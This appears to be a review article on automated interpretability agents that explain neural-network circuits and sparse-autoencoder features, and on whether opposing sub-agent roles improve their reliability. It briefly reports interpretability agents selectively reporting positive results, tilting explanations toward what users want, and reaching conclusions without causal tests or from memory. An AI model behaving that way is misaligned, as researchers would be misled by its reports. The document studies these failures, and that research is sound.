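# Assigning opposing roles to AI sub-agents that test explanations of neural networks

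## Automated interpretability and the roles sub-agents can be given

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network produces its behaviour, based on the computations inside it as well as its inputs and outputs. Researchers used to do this almost entirely by hand, but large language models now do a growing share of the work. In this approach, called automated interpretability, a language model acts as an agent that reads measurements taken inside another model, proposes what some part of that model does, runs experiments and writes up a conclusion. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warn that the explaining model can repeat one systematic error in everything it analyses, report positive results selectively, or bias its explanations towards what it infers the user would like.

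One proposed remedy is to split the work among sub-agents, which are instances of a language model with their own instructions and context, and to assign some of them to disagree. Courts, committees and intelligence agencies have long used similar arrangements. Whether such roles make an agent's explanations of a neural network correct more often depends on what the explanations claim and how they are tested.

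### What the agents explain

A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds to those numbers. The model's components are attention heads, which move information between positions, and MLP layers, which transform the information at each position separately. GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that researchers still study, has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers.

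A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out one behaviour. A mechanistic hypothesis is a claim about what an internal part computes and how that computation produces the behaviour.

Some hypotheses concern features instead of components. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rebuild the activations at one place in the model from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few of them at a time. Each direction is an SAE feature and ideally represents one concept. The features come without labels, so a person or an agent has to read the texts that activate a feature and write a description, such as "Python code that handles files", and that description may be wrong.

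### Three tools and one sentence

The best-known circuit completes sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. For example, "Mary" is the natural next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) proposed that GPT-2 small does this in three steps: it finds the names, discards any name that appears twice, and outputs the one that is left. Across 100,000 sentences of this kind, the model scored the correct name higher than the other name 99.3% of the time. The average gap between the two raw scores, called the logit difference, was 3.56, which would make "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

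Ablation removes a component and checks whether the behaviour gets worse. A crude method sets the component's output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value and later layers may rely on the usual one. Wang and colleagues instead replaced the output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names, which preserves the grammar but removes the information about who is who. If the logit difference then collapses, the component mattered for the behaviour.

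Activation patching replaces a component's output with its output on a different input. For example, the experimenter can run the model on a second sentence in which Mary does the giving, so that the right answer is "John", and then copy one head's activation into the run on the original sentence. If the prediction shifts towards "John", the head carries information that helps decide between the names. Ablation and patching are both causal interventions, because the experimenter changes something inside the network and observes how the output changes.

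The logit lens reads the activations at an intermediate layer without changing them. It applies the model's final step, which turns activations into scores for words, as if the computation had stopped at that layer. Applied layer by layer, it could show "Mary" rising in the ranking. The method takes little compute and its results are easy to read, but Barez and colleagues class it as correlational because it recovers information present in an activation that the model may not use.

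Wang and colleagues identified a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes, relying mainly on evidence from interventions. Duplicate Token Heads detect that "John" has occurred before. S-Inhibition Heads use this to turn attention away from "John", and Name Mover Heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. The other four classes assist, back up or oppose these heads.

An agent can run the same kind of investigation. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built one on Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025. The agent receives 20 example prompts and a list of components known to belong to a circuit, and it studies each component in rounds. In each round, it reads the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses that could explain them, and proposes the next experiments with a reason for each. Separate software runs the experiments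 and returns the output. The process ends when the agent states a final hypothesis without asking for another experiment. The agent averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component.

Some of the agent's experiments were sensible. To test whether a head responds to giving in particular, it wrote "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to", which keeps the names but removes the gift. But the loop doesn't require the agent to choose experiments that could disprove its preferred hypothesis, and agents working alone often skip causal tests.

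### Why one result fits several mechanisms

Even a well-run intervention can leave the mechanism unclear. Wang and colleagues knocked out all the Name Mover Heads at once, expecting the behaviour to break. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that don't normally do this job had taken it over. An investigator who saw only the 5% drop would wrongly conclude that the Name Movers hardly matter. It is just as easy to mistake part of a mechanism for the whole. If a model contains two separate circuits, each sufficient for the task, someone who finds one can show that it reproduces the behaviour perfectly and still miss the other.

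In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, and enumerated the possible explanations of how it worked. They found 85 different circuits that each reproduced the network's behaviour without error. For each circuit, there were on average 535.8 ways to assign logic gates to its neurons that were consistent with the activations. The other small networks they tested also each had more than one circuit interpretation. The counts don't carry over to language models, because these are toy networks and training one to do several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations. But the results show that an explanation can pass the usual tests without being the only one that does.

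Researchers can address this by stating their assumptions. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) use the slogan "Validation is not identification". They borrow "identification" from econometrics, where a causal claim is identified when the data and stated assumptions together single it out from its rivals. For activation patching, these assumptions include that the patch doesn't activate a dormant parallel pathway and that the circuit includes every pathway that matters. A large patching effect doesn't test either assumption.

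They audited ten interpretability papers, coding each on four dimensions.

| Dimension | What the coder asks | Result for ten papers |
|---|---|---|
| A. Claim in the abstract | Does it make a causal claim, and on what basis? | 0 explicit with a stated basis, 2 explicit without one, 8 implicit |
| B. Assumptions in the main text | Does the paper state its identification assumptions? | 0 in a dedicated section, 6 in part, 4 not at all |
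| C. Falsifiability | Does it test whether the assumptions could fail? | 0 with a test, 3 with a partial sensitivity analysis, 7 with neither |
| D. Substitution | Does a validation score stand in for the missing assumptions? | 5 yes, 3 partly, 2 no |

The two papers that separated validation from identification were both critiques of existing methods. In one, pushing the activations along the direction that supposedly encoded a feature changed the network's behaviour as expected, but pushing along an unrelated direction at right angles to it had the same effect.

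The sample is small and hand-picked, and one person did the coding. Lin and Liu extended the audit to 30 papers and used two coders, who saw only abstracts and basic details such as title and venue. The coders again found no paper with a dedicated section, but such a section would be in the body of a paper, so an abstract is a poor place to look for it. Lin and Liu counted substitution in 19 to 26 papers, depending on how they settled the coders' disagreements.

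Some of the audit's individual codes also look harsh. It gives the Mary-and-John paper a "no" for falsifiability, although Wang and colleagues defined a test of whether their circuit was complete. They searched for sets of heads whose removal made the circuit and the full model behave differently, and reported finding some where the gap reached 87% of the original logit difference. That is close to meeting the audit's criterion. The audit also describes their circuit as ten patched heads, where the original paper reports 26. Despite these objections, the audit still supports a narrower but useful conclusion, that papers seldom list the rival mechanisms their experiments failed to exclude. An agent that learned interpretability from such papers has little reason to list them either.

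### Three roles

A critic receives another agent's conclusion and preferably the data behind it. It must identify specific errors, such as a missing control, a misread number, or a step that doesn't follow, or report that it found none. The original agent then revises its work, or a judge other than the critic accepts or rejects the claim. The essay-scoring system in *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (2026) has an agent of roughly this kind, called the Skeptic. It reads an essay along with an Advocate's case for it, writes about the weaknesses, and may not assign a score. The Skeptic can't report that it found nothing wrong, which makes it somewhat closer to the next role.

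A devil's advocate receives the leading view and must argue against it, whatever it makes of the evidence. *RedDebate* (2025), a system in which models debate one another to make their responses safer, contains a plain example. The prompt for its "Devil Agent" requires it to dispute the named agents' answers whether or not they are correct, and to keep opposing them even after they improve. Its disagreement therefore carries no news about whether the answer is wrong, since it would have disagreed anyway. Any value lies in the particular objections it finds. Someone else has to decide, because the advocate's own verdict was fixed from the start. (Models do not always stay in an assigned role, as *When Roles Fail* (2026) reports for political statements.)

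An alternative-hypothesis generator receives the evidence, with or without the leading hypothesis, and must supply other explanations, each specific enough to predict the result of some experiment. It doesn't have to criticize any explanation. If the explanations predict different results, an experiment can decide between them; otherwise, a judge has to. A single agent can also perform this role as one step in its procedure, as the agent of Haklay and colleagues does when it writes down three to five hypotheses. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) similarly told one of their single agents to note the ambiguities, propose interpretations, evaluate them, pick one, and then answer.

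Working systems blend the roles. Another design by Tran and Kiela includes a Skeptic that points out pitfalls or alternative interpretations, so it is both critic and generator, and an aggregator merges its output with that of three other workers. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a skeptic looks for inconsistencies, a verifier checks proposed answers, and a synthesizer condenses the debate into one answer. In a design like that, the final merge can still drop a correct objection. If a trial reports only the final answers, readers can't tell whether the skeptic was useless or the synthesizer ignored its good objections.

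### What disagreement can change

"Structured disagreement" covers all of these arrangements, and it can act at three different points in an investigation.

Assigning opposing roles can change which hypotheses the agents consider. Suppose an agent concludes that GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" by finding the recipient of the drink. A sub-agent assigned to generate rival hypotheses might suggest that the model picks the name that appears only once. Both hypotheses predict "Mary" for this sentence, so an agent that never considered the second would see only evidence that supports the first.

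Assigning opposing roles can change which experiments the agents run. The two hypotheses lead to different predictions if an extra sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", comes before the gift. Mary is still the recipient, but both names appear twice. Wang and colleagues ran this test, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, against 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated John's name instead. Repetition therefore matters a good deal, but it can't be the whole explanation, since the model still chose "Mary" in most cases. Wang and colleagues say that they don't fully understand why.

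Assigning opposing roles can also change how the agents judge evidence they already have. For example, a critic might object that 23% is too low to support the repetition hypothesis by itself. Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, an intelligence-analysis technique that scores each item of evidence against every hypothesis, also mainly affects how evidence is judged.

Discussion alone helps least when agents are judging an explanation, and the reason is mathematical. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proves that if all the agents see the same evidence, and none has private information that bears on the answer, exchanging messages cannot add information about the answer. Discussion may still help a model that has not made full use of the evidence, as any further thinking may. A critic can add information by getting a new intervention run, such as another patching experiment, because the result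 comes from outside the conversation.

### Reliability and equal budgets

Reliability here means the share of accepted conclusions that are correct, measured against ground truth where it is known. If a system accepts 40 explanations and 30 are right, its reliability is 75%. If a critic then blocks 20 of them, 8 wrong and 12 right, reliability rises to 90%, but the number of correct explanations accepted falls from 30 to 18. Evaluations should therefore report the number of correct conclusions accepted as well as the percentage.

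Barez and colleagues recommend testing automated pipelines on features or mechanisms whose explanation is already known, and publishing an estimated error rate with every automated finding. Few such explanations exist, and often the only one available for comparison is a published human analysis, which may be incomplete.

A fair trial of roles must also control for effort. Several agents talking over several rounds use far more computation than one agent answering once, and extra computation helps by itself. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for the difference. If $K$ agents talk for $T$ rounds, each reading the others' messages from the round before, the run costs as many tokens as

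$$k = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)r$$

independent answers from a single agent, where $r$ is the share of one answer's tokens that the model writes, as opposed to reads in the prompt. With three agents, two rounds and $r = 0.5$, that makes nine. A comparison with one answer from one agent would credit the roles with whatever nine attempts can do.

The mistake is common. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine published studies of multi-agent systems and found 123 comparisons in which the system beat a single pass by one model and the study also reported a baseline that drew several samples. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared against that stronger baseline. By his rule, the baseline must have at least as many resources as the multi-agent system to show that communication helps, and no more than the system to show that it doesn't.

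Tran and Kiela gave each design the same budget of thinking tokens, counting only the text a model generates while reasoning. They used models from 2025 and questions that required chaining several facts together. With 500 tokens, a single agent averaged 39.0% correct, the design with a Skeptic 36.5% and a two-agent debate 38.0%. With 100 tokens, the single agent did worst (29.0%, against 36.3% and 37.0%), but no design produced useful reasoning with so few. At every larger budget, the single agent was the best or statistically level with the best. They argue that a message between agents can contain no more about the answer than the context its sender wrote it from, and usually contains less. The argument depends on a single agent using its whole context well. When the context is long or noisy, they expect several agents to catch up. An agent working from a long log of experiments may have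 such a context.

Budget matching is harder in interpretability for two reasons. First, explanations are free text, so a majority vote among independent attempts won't work. For such outputs, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends a baseline in which one more model call reads all the attempts and writes the final answer, using the same total number of tokens. Second, experiments are also a resource, and he counts calls to external tools separately from tokens. If a critic's objections lead to ten more patching runs, the single agent needs ten more too. Otherwise, any benefit from the extra experiments will be wrongly attributed to the critic.

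## One agent working alone on circuits

Any team of sub-agents has to beat a single agent that forms the hypotheses, runs the tests and judges the results by itself. Two studies from 2026 tested such an agent. Haklay and colleagues had theirs re-explain circuits that human researchers had already published, and they ended up doubting the comparison with the published explanations as much as they doubted the agent. The other group used small networks whose workings they already knew, so they could see at which step an investigation went wrong.

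### Six published circuits

Haklay and colleagues ran their agent, which has to write several hypotheses in every round, on six circuits from the literature.

| Task | Model | Example | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" | Mary |
| Indirect object | Pythia-160M | Sentences of the same kind | The name that isn't the giver's |
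| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | Any ending above 32 |
| Acronyms | GPT-2 small | "The Chief Executive Officer -> CE" | O |
| Coloured objects | GPT-2 XL | A list of coloured objects, then "What color is the pencil?" | blue |
| Entity tracking | LLaMA-7B | A list of boxes and contents, then "Box F contains the" | apple |

The agent was instructed to design experiments that "refine or falsify" its hypotheses, and it was required to use patching. But when it decided that a hypothesis was proved, no second agent checked that decision.

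After describing every component, the system grouped the components by function. Haklay and colleagues used GPT-5 as a judge to compare the output with the published account on three metrics: whether each component's description matched the experts', whether each group's description matched theirs, and how many components were in the right group.

The agent looked competitive with the experts on these metrics. But despite making 6,382 tool calls, it scored no better than a one-shot baseline, in which the same model explains a component in a single pass without refining its hypothesis.

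One of its runs suggests a reason. The agent was studying head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9) of GPT-2 small, one of the Name Mover Heads in the Mary-and-John circuit. It saw that the head attends strongly to the person who isn't giving anything, and wrote five hypotheses. Four were versions of the idea that the head finds the person who isn't acting, and the fifth was that it picks names by position. None mentioned that the giver's name appears twice, the cue Wang and colleagues found the circuit relies on. The agent then wrote new sentences with different verbs and a different order of names, but the acting person's name still appeared twice, so the experiments couldn't separate "not acting" from "not repeated". The agent's final hypothesis described a mechanism for identifying human recipients, and it added that such a specialization "makes evolutionary sense".

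The description matches the published role fairly well, since Name Movers do copy the recipient's name, but it doesn't explain why they attend to that name. Five hypotheses can still be nearly identical, and a rule that sets only the number of hypotheses won't detect this.

### Memory, guessing and doubtful labels

Haklay and colleagues think the metrics are a large part of the problem. They found that Claude Opus 4.1 had memorized the Mary-and-John circuit. Given only the circuit's name and one example sentence, with no experiments or web access, it listed the heads by number. Its list matched the published one exactly for four classes of heads, but it wrongly included two extra heads among the Duplicate Token Heads. GPT-5, the judge, also reproduced the circuit from memory, with more mistakes.

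This kind of memorisation is easy to miss. Claude never mentioned during its analysis that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations didn't use the original paper's terminology. Although it could recite the findings when asked, its answers weren't perfect. A good score on this circuit could therefore come from the experiments, memory, or both.

The model may also guess the circuit, which is a separate threat. On entity tracking, Claude repeatedly said it didn't know the circuit, then produced a high-level algorithm much like the published one. There are only a few sensible ways to look up what is in Box F, so a model that understands the task can often guess the parts.

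To find out whether the agent used its evidence at all, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the evidence. They shuffled the output of each tool and mixed the result with the real output:

$$\text{result shown} = (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{real result} + \alpha\cdot\text{shuffled result}$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the agent sees the true numbers, and at $\alpha = 1$ it sees only shuffled ones. The Mary-and-John task was run three times at each of seven values of $\alpha$. Both the agent and the one-shot baseline got much worse once $\alpha$ passed 0.7, so memory can't explain all of their performance. Below 0.7, performance barely changed, which is harder to interpret. At $\alpha = 0.7$, a real probability of 0.9 for "Mary" shrinks to about 0.27, while some random word gets about 0.63. The agent may still have found the pattern by comparing many sentences, or it may have used memory to make up for the lost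 information, and the experiment doesn't distinguish the two.

The published answers are also less reliable than the metrics require. In the Pythia-160M circuit, the literature labels head 2.6 a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one and copies information forward. Haklay and colleagues found that the previous token receives the head's strongest attention in only 42% of cases. The circuit comes from *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, by Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024). When they tracked it through training, they kept a head if it scored above 10% on a test of its supposed function and if ablating it lowered the logit difference, so a head that mostly does something else can pass.

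Entity tracking has the same problem on a larger scale. The original study grouped 40 heads as "value fetchers", which should attend to the object in the box that the question asks about. Haklay and colleagues tested all 40 on 500 examples. For 28 of the heads, the correct object received the most attention in fewer than half of the examples, and for one of those heads it did so in 2%. A head can attend to the right object without ranking it first, so this doesn't prove that all 28 labels are wrong. But an agent that reported that the 2% head isn't a value fetcher would lose marks.

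In any trial of opposing roles, if a critic persuades the agent to drop a published label that is wrong, the metric would count that as harm.

### Scoring without an expert answer

As an alternative, Haklay and colleagues proposed a score that doesn't use published explanations, based on what they call swap-invariance. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should leave the model's output almost unchanged. They exchanged two parts of each pair of heads separately: the KQ part, which determines where a head looks, and the OV part, which determines what it writes once it has looked. The distance between heads $h_1$ and $h_2$ is then

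$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2)=\tfrac12\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}}+\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}}\right)$$

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far the model's next-word probabilities move after the swap. They averaged over 40 examples per task.

The silhouette score uses these distances to check how well an agent has grouped the heads. It compares each head's average distance to the other heads in its group with its average distance to those in the nearest other group. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and a high value means that heads are interchangeable within groups but not between them.

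| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent (mean) | One-shot (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

(Greater-than is missing. All of its attention heads share one published role, so there would be no second group to compare them with.)

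Both systems beat random grouping but mostly score well below the human groups. The agent scores higher than the one-shot baseline on two tasks and lower on three, and repeated runs of the same system often differ by more than the two systems do. So the agent's extra experiments show no clear benefit here either, on a score that memorised labels can't directly inflate.

The metric evaluates only the grouping, so an agent could put the right heads together and be wrong about what they do. How the swap is done also matters. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) compared exchanging two whole layers with copying one over the other, and found that the two tests can give sharply different results about which layers are redundant. Haklay and colleagues present their metric as a proof of concept. On four tasks, runs that scored higher on it also tended to match the published groupings better, but on Pythia-160M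 the correlation was close to zero (0.03).

### Networks with known answers

A cleaner test needs circuits whose true explanation is known and which no model has read about. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) built such a benchmark, AgenticInterpBench. Each network begins as a short program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to things a transformer can do. A compiler turns the program into transformer weights. Retraining then makes the weights more like an ordinary model's while preserving each component's role in the program. Khan and colleagues could therefore trace every component to a line of code and write down its role. They left out the two versions of the Mary-and-John task because of the memorisation problem.

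The benchmark has 84 circuits and 163 components, about two per circuit. A typical network reads a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For "c, x, a", the output is 0, 1/2, 1/3. The MLP in the first layer detects whether the current letter is "x", and an attention head in the next layer averages the results over all positions so far.

Their agent, HyVE (short for Hypothesize, Validate, Explain), works through one component at a time:

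1. It observes. The model plans a measurement, writes Python code to carry it out and summarizes the result. Khan and colleagues forbid interventions at this stage.
2. It hypothesizes. The model writes a single claim about what the component computes, where, and what it passes on.
3. It validates. The model plans a causal intervention, states what the hypothesis predicts, runs the code and rules "support" or "refute". It has instructions to refute when the result is ambiguous.
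4. After a refutation it returns to step 2 with the failed claim in view. If three hypotheses fail, HyVE keeps the last one as a tentative answer.

After working through all the components, the model gives each one a role tag and a short description, and infers what task the whole network performs.

This worked well on the MLP layer in the example. HyVE, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, found that the layer's output for "x" was about 2.65 away from its outputs for other letters, which were all within 0.07 of one another. It hypothesized that the layer detects "x", then tested this by replacing the layer's output at an "x" with its output for another letter. The network behaved almost exactly as if the letter itself had changed, with a normalized effect of 0.97. The reverse patch had an effect of 0.99.

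### How the models did

Khan and colleagues ran HyVE on four models, all of which newer models have since surpassed. Two of them, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also judged the descriptions and the inferred tasks, and the lower of their two scores counted. The last two rows of the table come from human ratings of 17 sampled components.

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
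|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role tag | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Description quality (0–1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct overall task | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Code that ran without error | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Hypothesis follows from observation (0–2) | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.41 |
| Plan tests the hypothesis (0–2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

The role tag scores are less impressive than they look, because the type of component narrows down the five possible tags. In this benchmark, attention heads are always Aggregators or Routers, and MLP layers are always Mappers, Combiners or Indicators. Calling every attention head an Aggregator and every MLP layer a Mapper, without running anything, would score 64%, barely below Qwen's 67%. Description quality is a better guide, and even the best model earned only 59% of the available credit for it.

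The two rows of human ratings are the most useful for finding the weak step. For the three stronger models, 16 of 17 hypotheses followed fully from what the model had observed, but the plans for testing them were worse. A plan scored 1 if it was relevant but left important alternatives open, and the average scores for Claude and Gemini are closer to 1 than to the full score of 2.

For example, one plan for testing the attention head in the "fraction of x" network was to ablate it on sequences with different fractions of "x" and see whether the output got worse. This would show that the head matters, but not whether it averages over all earlier positions, as it actually does, or attends mainly to positions holding an "x". One of HyVE's descriptions made the second claim and lost a mark for it. Comparing the head's attention to "x" with its attention to other letters would have shown which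 description was correct.

The contrast between hypotheses and plans is less certain than the table suggests. A single author rated the hypotheses, while two people rated the plans and the lower rating counted, which reduces the plan scores. The two raters also agreed poorly on the plans, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.37 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.83 for descriptions. However, model judges that scored all the plans ranked the four models in the same order as the human raters, which is somewhat reassuring.

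The hypothesis rating also doesn't measure whether HyVE considered the right alternatives, because HyVE writes only one hypothesis at a time. A hypothesis can follow from an observation and still be false, and a rival hypothesis might follow from it just as well. The run on head 9.9 suggests that an agent may overlook the right alternatives.

### What the tests contributed

Khan and colleagues also removed parts of the loop and ran the whole benchmark again. When they removed validation, the first hypothesis went straight into the final explanation.

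| Model | Description quality: full / no observation / no validation | Correct overall task: full / no observation / no validation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 / 0.47 / 0.45 | 0.63 / 0.59 / 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.58 / 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.75 / 0.57 / 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.59 / 0.52 / 0.53 | 0.83 / 0.73 / 0.69 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.25 / 0.21 / 0.24 | 0.25 / 0.23 / 0.24 |

Testing improved descriptions by at most seven points. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but its descriptions improved by only one point, probably because nearly half of its code crashed. Typical errors were mismatched array shapes and miscounted token positions. When Khan and colleagues repeated runs on part of the benchmark, GPT-5.4's task score had a standard deviation of four points, so its three-point gain there could be noise.

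On these networks, it is partly true that testing adds little to observation and a decent guess, because the networks are small, their tasks are simple, and the first guess is often right. But a test that crashes or can't tell two mechanisms apart can't correct a wrong guess, so these numbers measure only what HyVE's tests contributed, not what better tests would.

Without prescribed steps, an agent often doesn't test its explanations. Khan and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, the same model and information as HyVE on 31 of the circuits, but not HyVE's prescribed steps. It ran a causal intervention on only 15 of the 31. On 12 it relied on observation alone, and on 4 it inferred the answer from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network. It still identified the overall task as often as HyVE did, 76.7% of the time, though HyVE did better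 on role tags and component descriptions. The score for the overall task therefore doesn't measure whether an explanation has causal evidence behind it, and about half of these had none. Haklay and colleagues found the same problem in comparisons with experts.

HyVE fixed this omission with a mandatory step, without needing a second agent. A critic that mainly points out missing interventions would be an inefficient way to get the same result.

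### Addition in Llama-3-8B

Khan and colleagues then tried HyVE on a naturally trained model, Llama-3-8B, doing sums of the form A + B + C. They worked out reference roles for ten components by running their own interventions on 99 sums. Five are attention heads that carry the numbers to the final position, one is an MLP layer that helps with the arithmetic, and the other four are decoys. One decoy is the last MLP layer. Under the logit lens, the correct answer is among its top five words 57% of the time, but removing the layer lowers accuracy only from 100% to 99%. Removing the main head that carries A lowers it to 19%.

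| Model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini, which had written the best descriptions on the benchmark, got seven of the ten components wrong. It often took a positional pattern or a strong logit-lens signal as proof that a component had a causal role. The benchmark could hardly have revealed this habit, because every component in it does have one. HyVE's standard prompt also includes the statement that the listed components are causally relevant. If the Llama runs used the same wording, it was false for four of the ten and would have encouraged the mistake. Claude and GPT-5.4 mostly avoided it.

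The loop also had a clear success here. HyVE, with Claude, first guessed that head 16.1 was a main carrier of C. It removed the head and accuracy didn't drop, so it rejected this hypothesis. It then guessed that the head was a backup that matters only when two stronger heads are gone. It removed all three and accuracy fell further, as predicted. A single agent could work this out because its prediction was specific enough for an experiment to refute. Wang and colleagues found the same kind of redundancy in the Name Movers.

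### Where an opposing role could help

Across these experiments, testing goes wrong more often than hypothesizing, at least for the stronger models. Disagreement between agents is relevant to only some of the testing failures. Crashed code calls for better tools, and missing interventions call for a rule requiring them. Disagreement is relevant when the agent plans a test that can't distinguish its hypothesis from similar ones, or when it reads a result too generously.

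The natural time for a critic to catch a weak plan is before the experiment runs. The critic would read the hypothesis and the plan, and would have to name another mechanism that predicts the same outcome. In the "fraction of x" network, one sentence about preferential attention would have been enough to show that ablation wouldn't settle the question. An agent that generates rival hypotheses could serve the same purpose by giving the experiment alternatives to distinguish between. Some agents that explain SAE features already maintain competing hypotheses. Checking finished research, as the system MechEvalAgent does, may find the same flaw, but then somebody has to run the experiment again.

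Misread results are a harder case. In HyVE, the model that proposed the hypothesis also judges whether the evidence supports it, which invites confirmation bias. A separate judge would have no hypothesis to defend. But Gemini's errors seem to come from a general tendency to infer a causal role from a strong signal, and a second copy of Gemini would probably share it. Newer models still misread results. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) found that agents wrote good contrasting texts to identify SAE features but then often misread the measurements. For example, Claude Opus 5 chose a feature for Portuguese that had responded more strongly to the English control Claude itself had written.

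Neither Haklay and colleagues nor Khan and colleagues tried an opposing role, so the case for one is untested. HyVE cost $1.76 per circuit with Claude and $0.40 with Gemini. A test of adding a critic would have to give HyVE alone the same total budget, since a lone agent could spend the critic's share on a fourth hypothesis or a second intervention.

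## Agents that keep rival explanations of a feature

A sparse autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features in a single layer, far too many to label by hand. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues built an open-source pipeline to label them automatically, described in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). The research group EleutherAI maintains the pipeline as a library called Delphi. A language model reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes one description in a single pass. The website Neuronpedia publishes labels made in much the same way.

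Several newer systems, unlike HyVE, hold more than one explanation of the same feature or neuron and test them on new text.

### A prompt that separates two explanations

Neuronpedia labeled one feature in Qwen3-4B, a small open model, as negative contractions ending in "n't". In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) concluded that the feature responds only to "can't".

An agent that holds both explanations needs to test a sentence for which their predictions differ, such as "She won't swim". The broad explanation predicts that the feature will activate, and the narrow one predicts that it won't. "She can't swim" and "She enjoys swimming" don't help the agent choose, because both explanations predict activation for the first and none for the second. When SAGE tried "won't" and "don't", the feature didn't activate at all, so the broad explanation was wrong.

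An agent could run a thousand sentences of the first two kinds and get a nearly perfect score for either explanation. The matrix in Analysis of Competing Hypotheses is meant to expose such evidence, which fits every hypothesis. The useful negative examples are similar to the positive ones. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) found in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* that negative sentences chosen for their similarity to the activating ones were better at falsifying explanations, which tend to be too broad.

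The surviving explanation may still have rivals. For example, the feature might respond to inability in general, which the sentence "She is unable to swim" would test.

### SAGE

SAGE divides the work among four roles, all played by GPT-5. An Explainer reads ten texts that strongly activate the feature and writes several explanations. A Designer writes a text to test each one, and an Analyzer reads the resulting activations. A Reviewer then decides whether to accept, reject or refine the explanation, or to keep it and try another test. Once testing ends, the Reviewer combines the accepted explanations into a final description.

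SAGE doesn't require explanations to compete. It tests each one with text that should activate the feature if that explanation is right, but the same text can support more than one explanation, as "She can't swim" would in the example. SAGE can also accept several explanations and report them as separate meanings of one feature. Its prompts partly address the lack of competition by requiring at least one hypothesis about what should not activate the feature and by letting the Reviewer ask for more negative tests.

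Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia on ten features from each of four layers in three models, again using GPT-5 to write the Neuronpedia-style explanations. Generative accuracy is the share of new sentences, written by a model from the explanation alone, that strongly activate the feature. Predictive accuracy is the correlation between the feature's real activations on unseen text and those a model predicts from the explanation. Averaged over the twelve layers, SAGE scored 0.59 on generative accuracy, compared with 0.30 for Neuronpedia, and 0.71 on predictive accuracy, compared with 0.64.

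The larger gain comes partly from narrower explanations. An explanation that covers only "can't" leads to sentences that all contain "can't", so it would score well even if the feature also responded to other things. Predictive accuracy is a better check for such omissions, and it improved much less.

Han and colleagues also varied the number of starting explanations. Predictive accuracy was 0.648 with five, 0.664 with ten and 0.667 with fifteen, and they note that the additional explanations were often redundant. Of the experiments on these systems, this one comes closest to measuring what rival explanations add. But it leaves out the most informative case, a run that starts with one explanation and gets the same number of tests.

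### InterpAgent

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents InterpAgent, a system in which a supervisor passes requests to two sub-agents. FeatureFinder looks for features related to a topic, and FeatureExplainer works out what a given feature responds to. Neither sub-agent is assigned to oppose the other.

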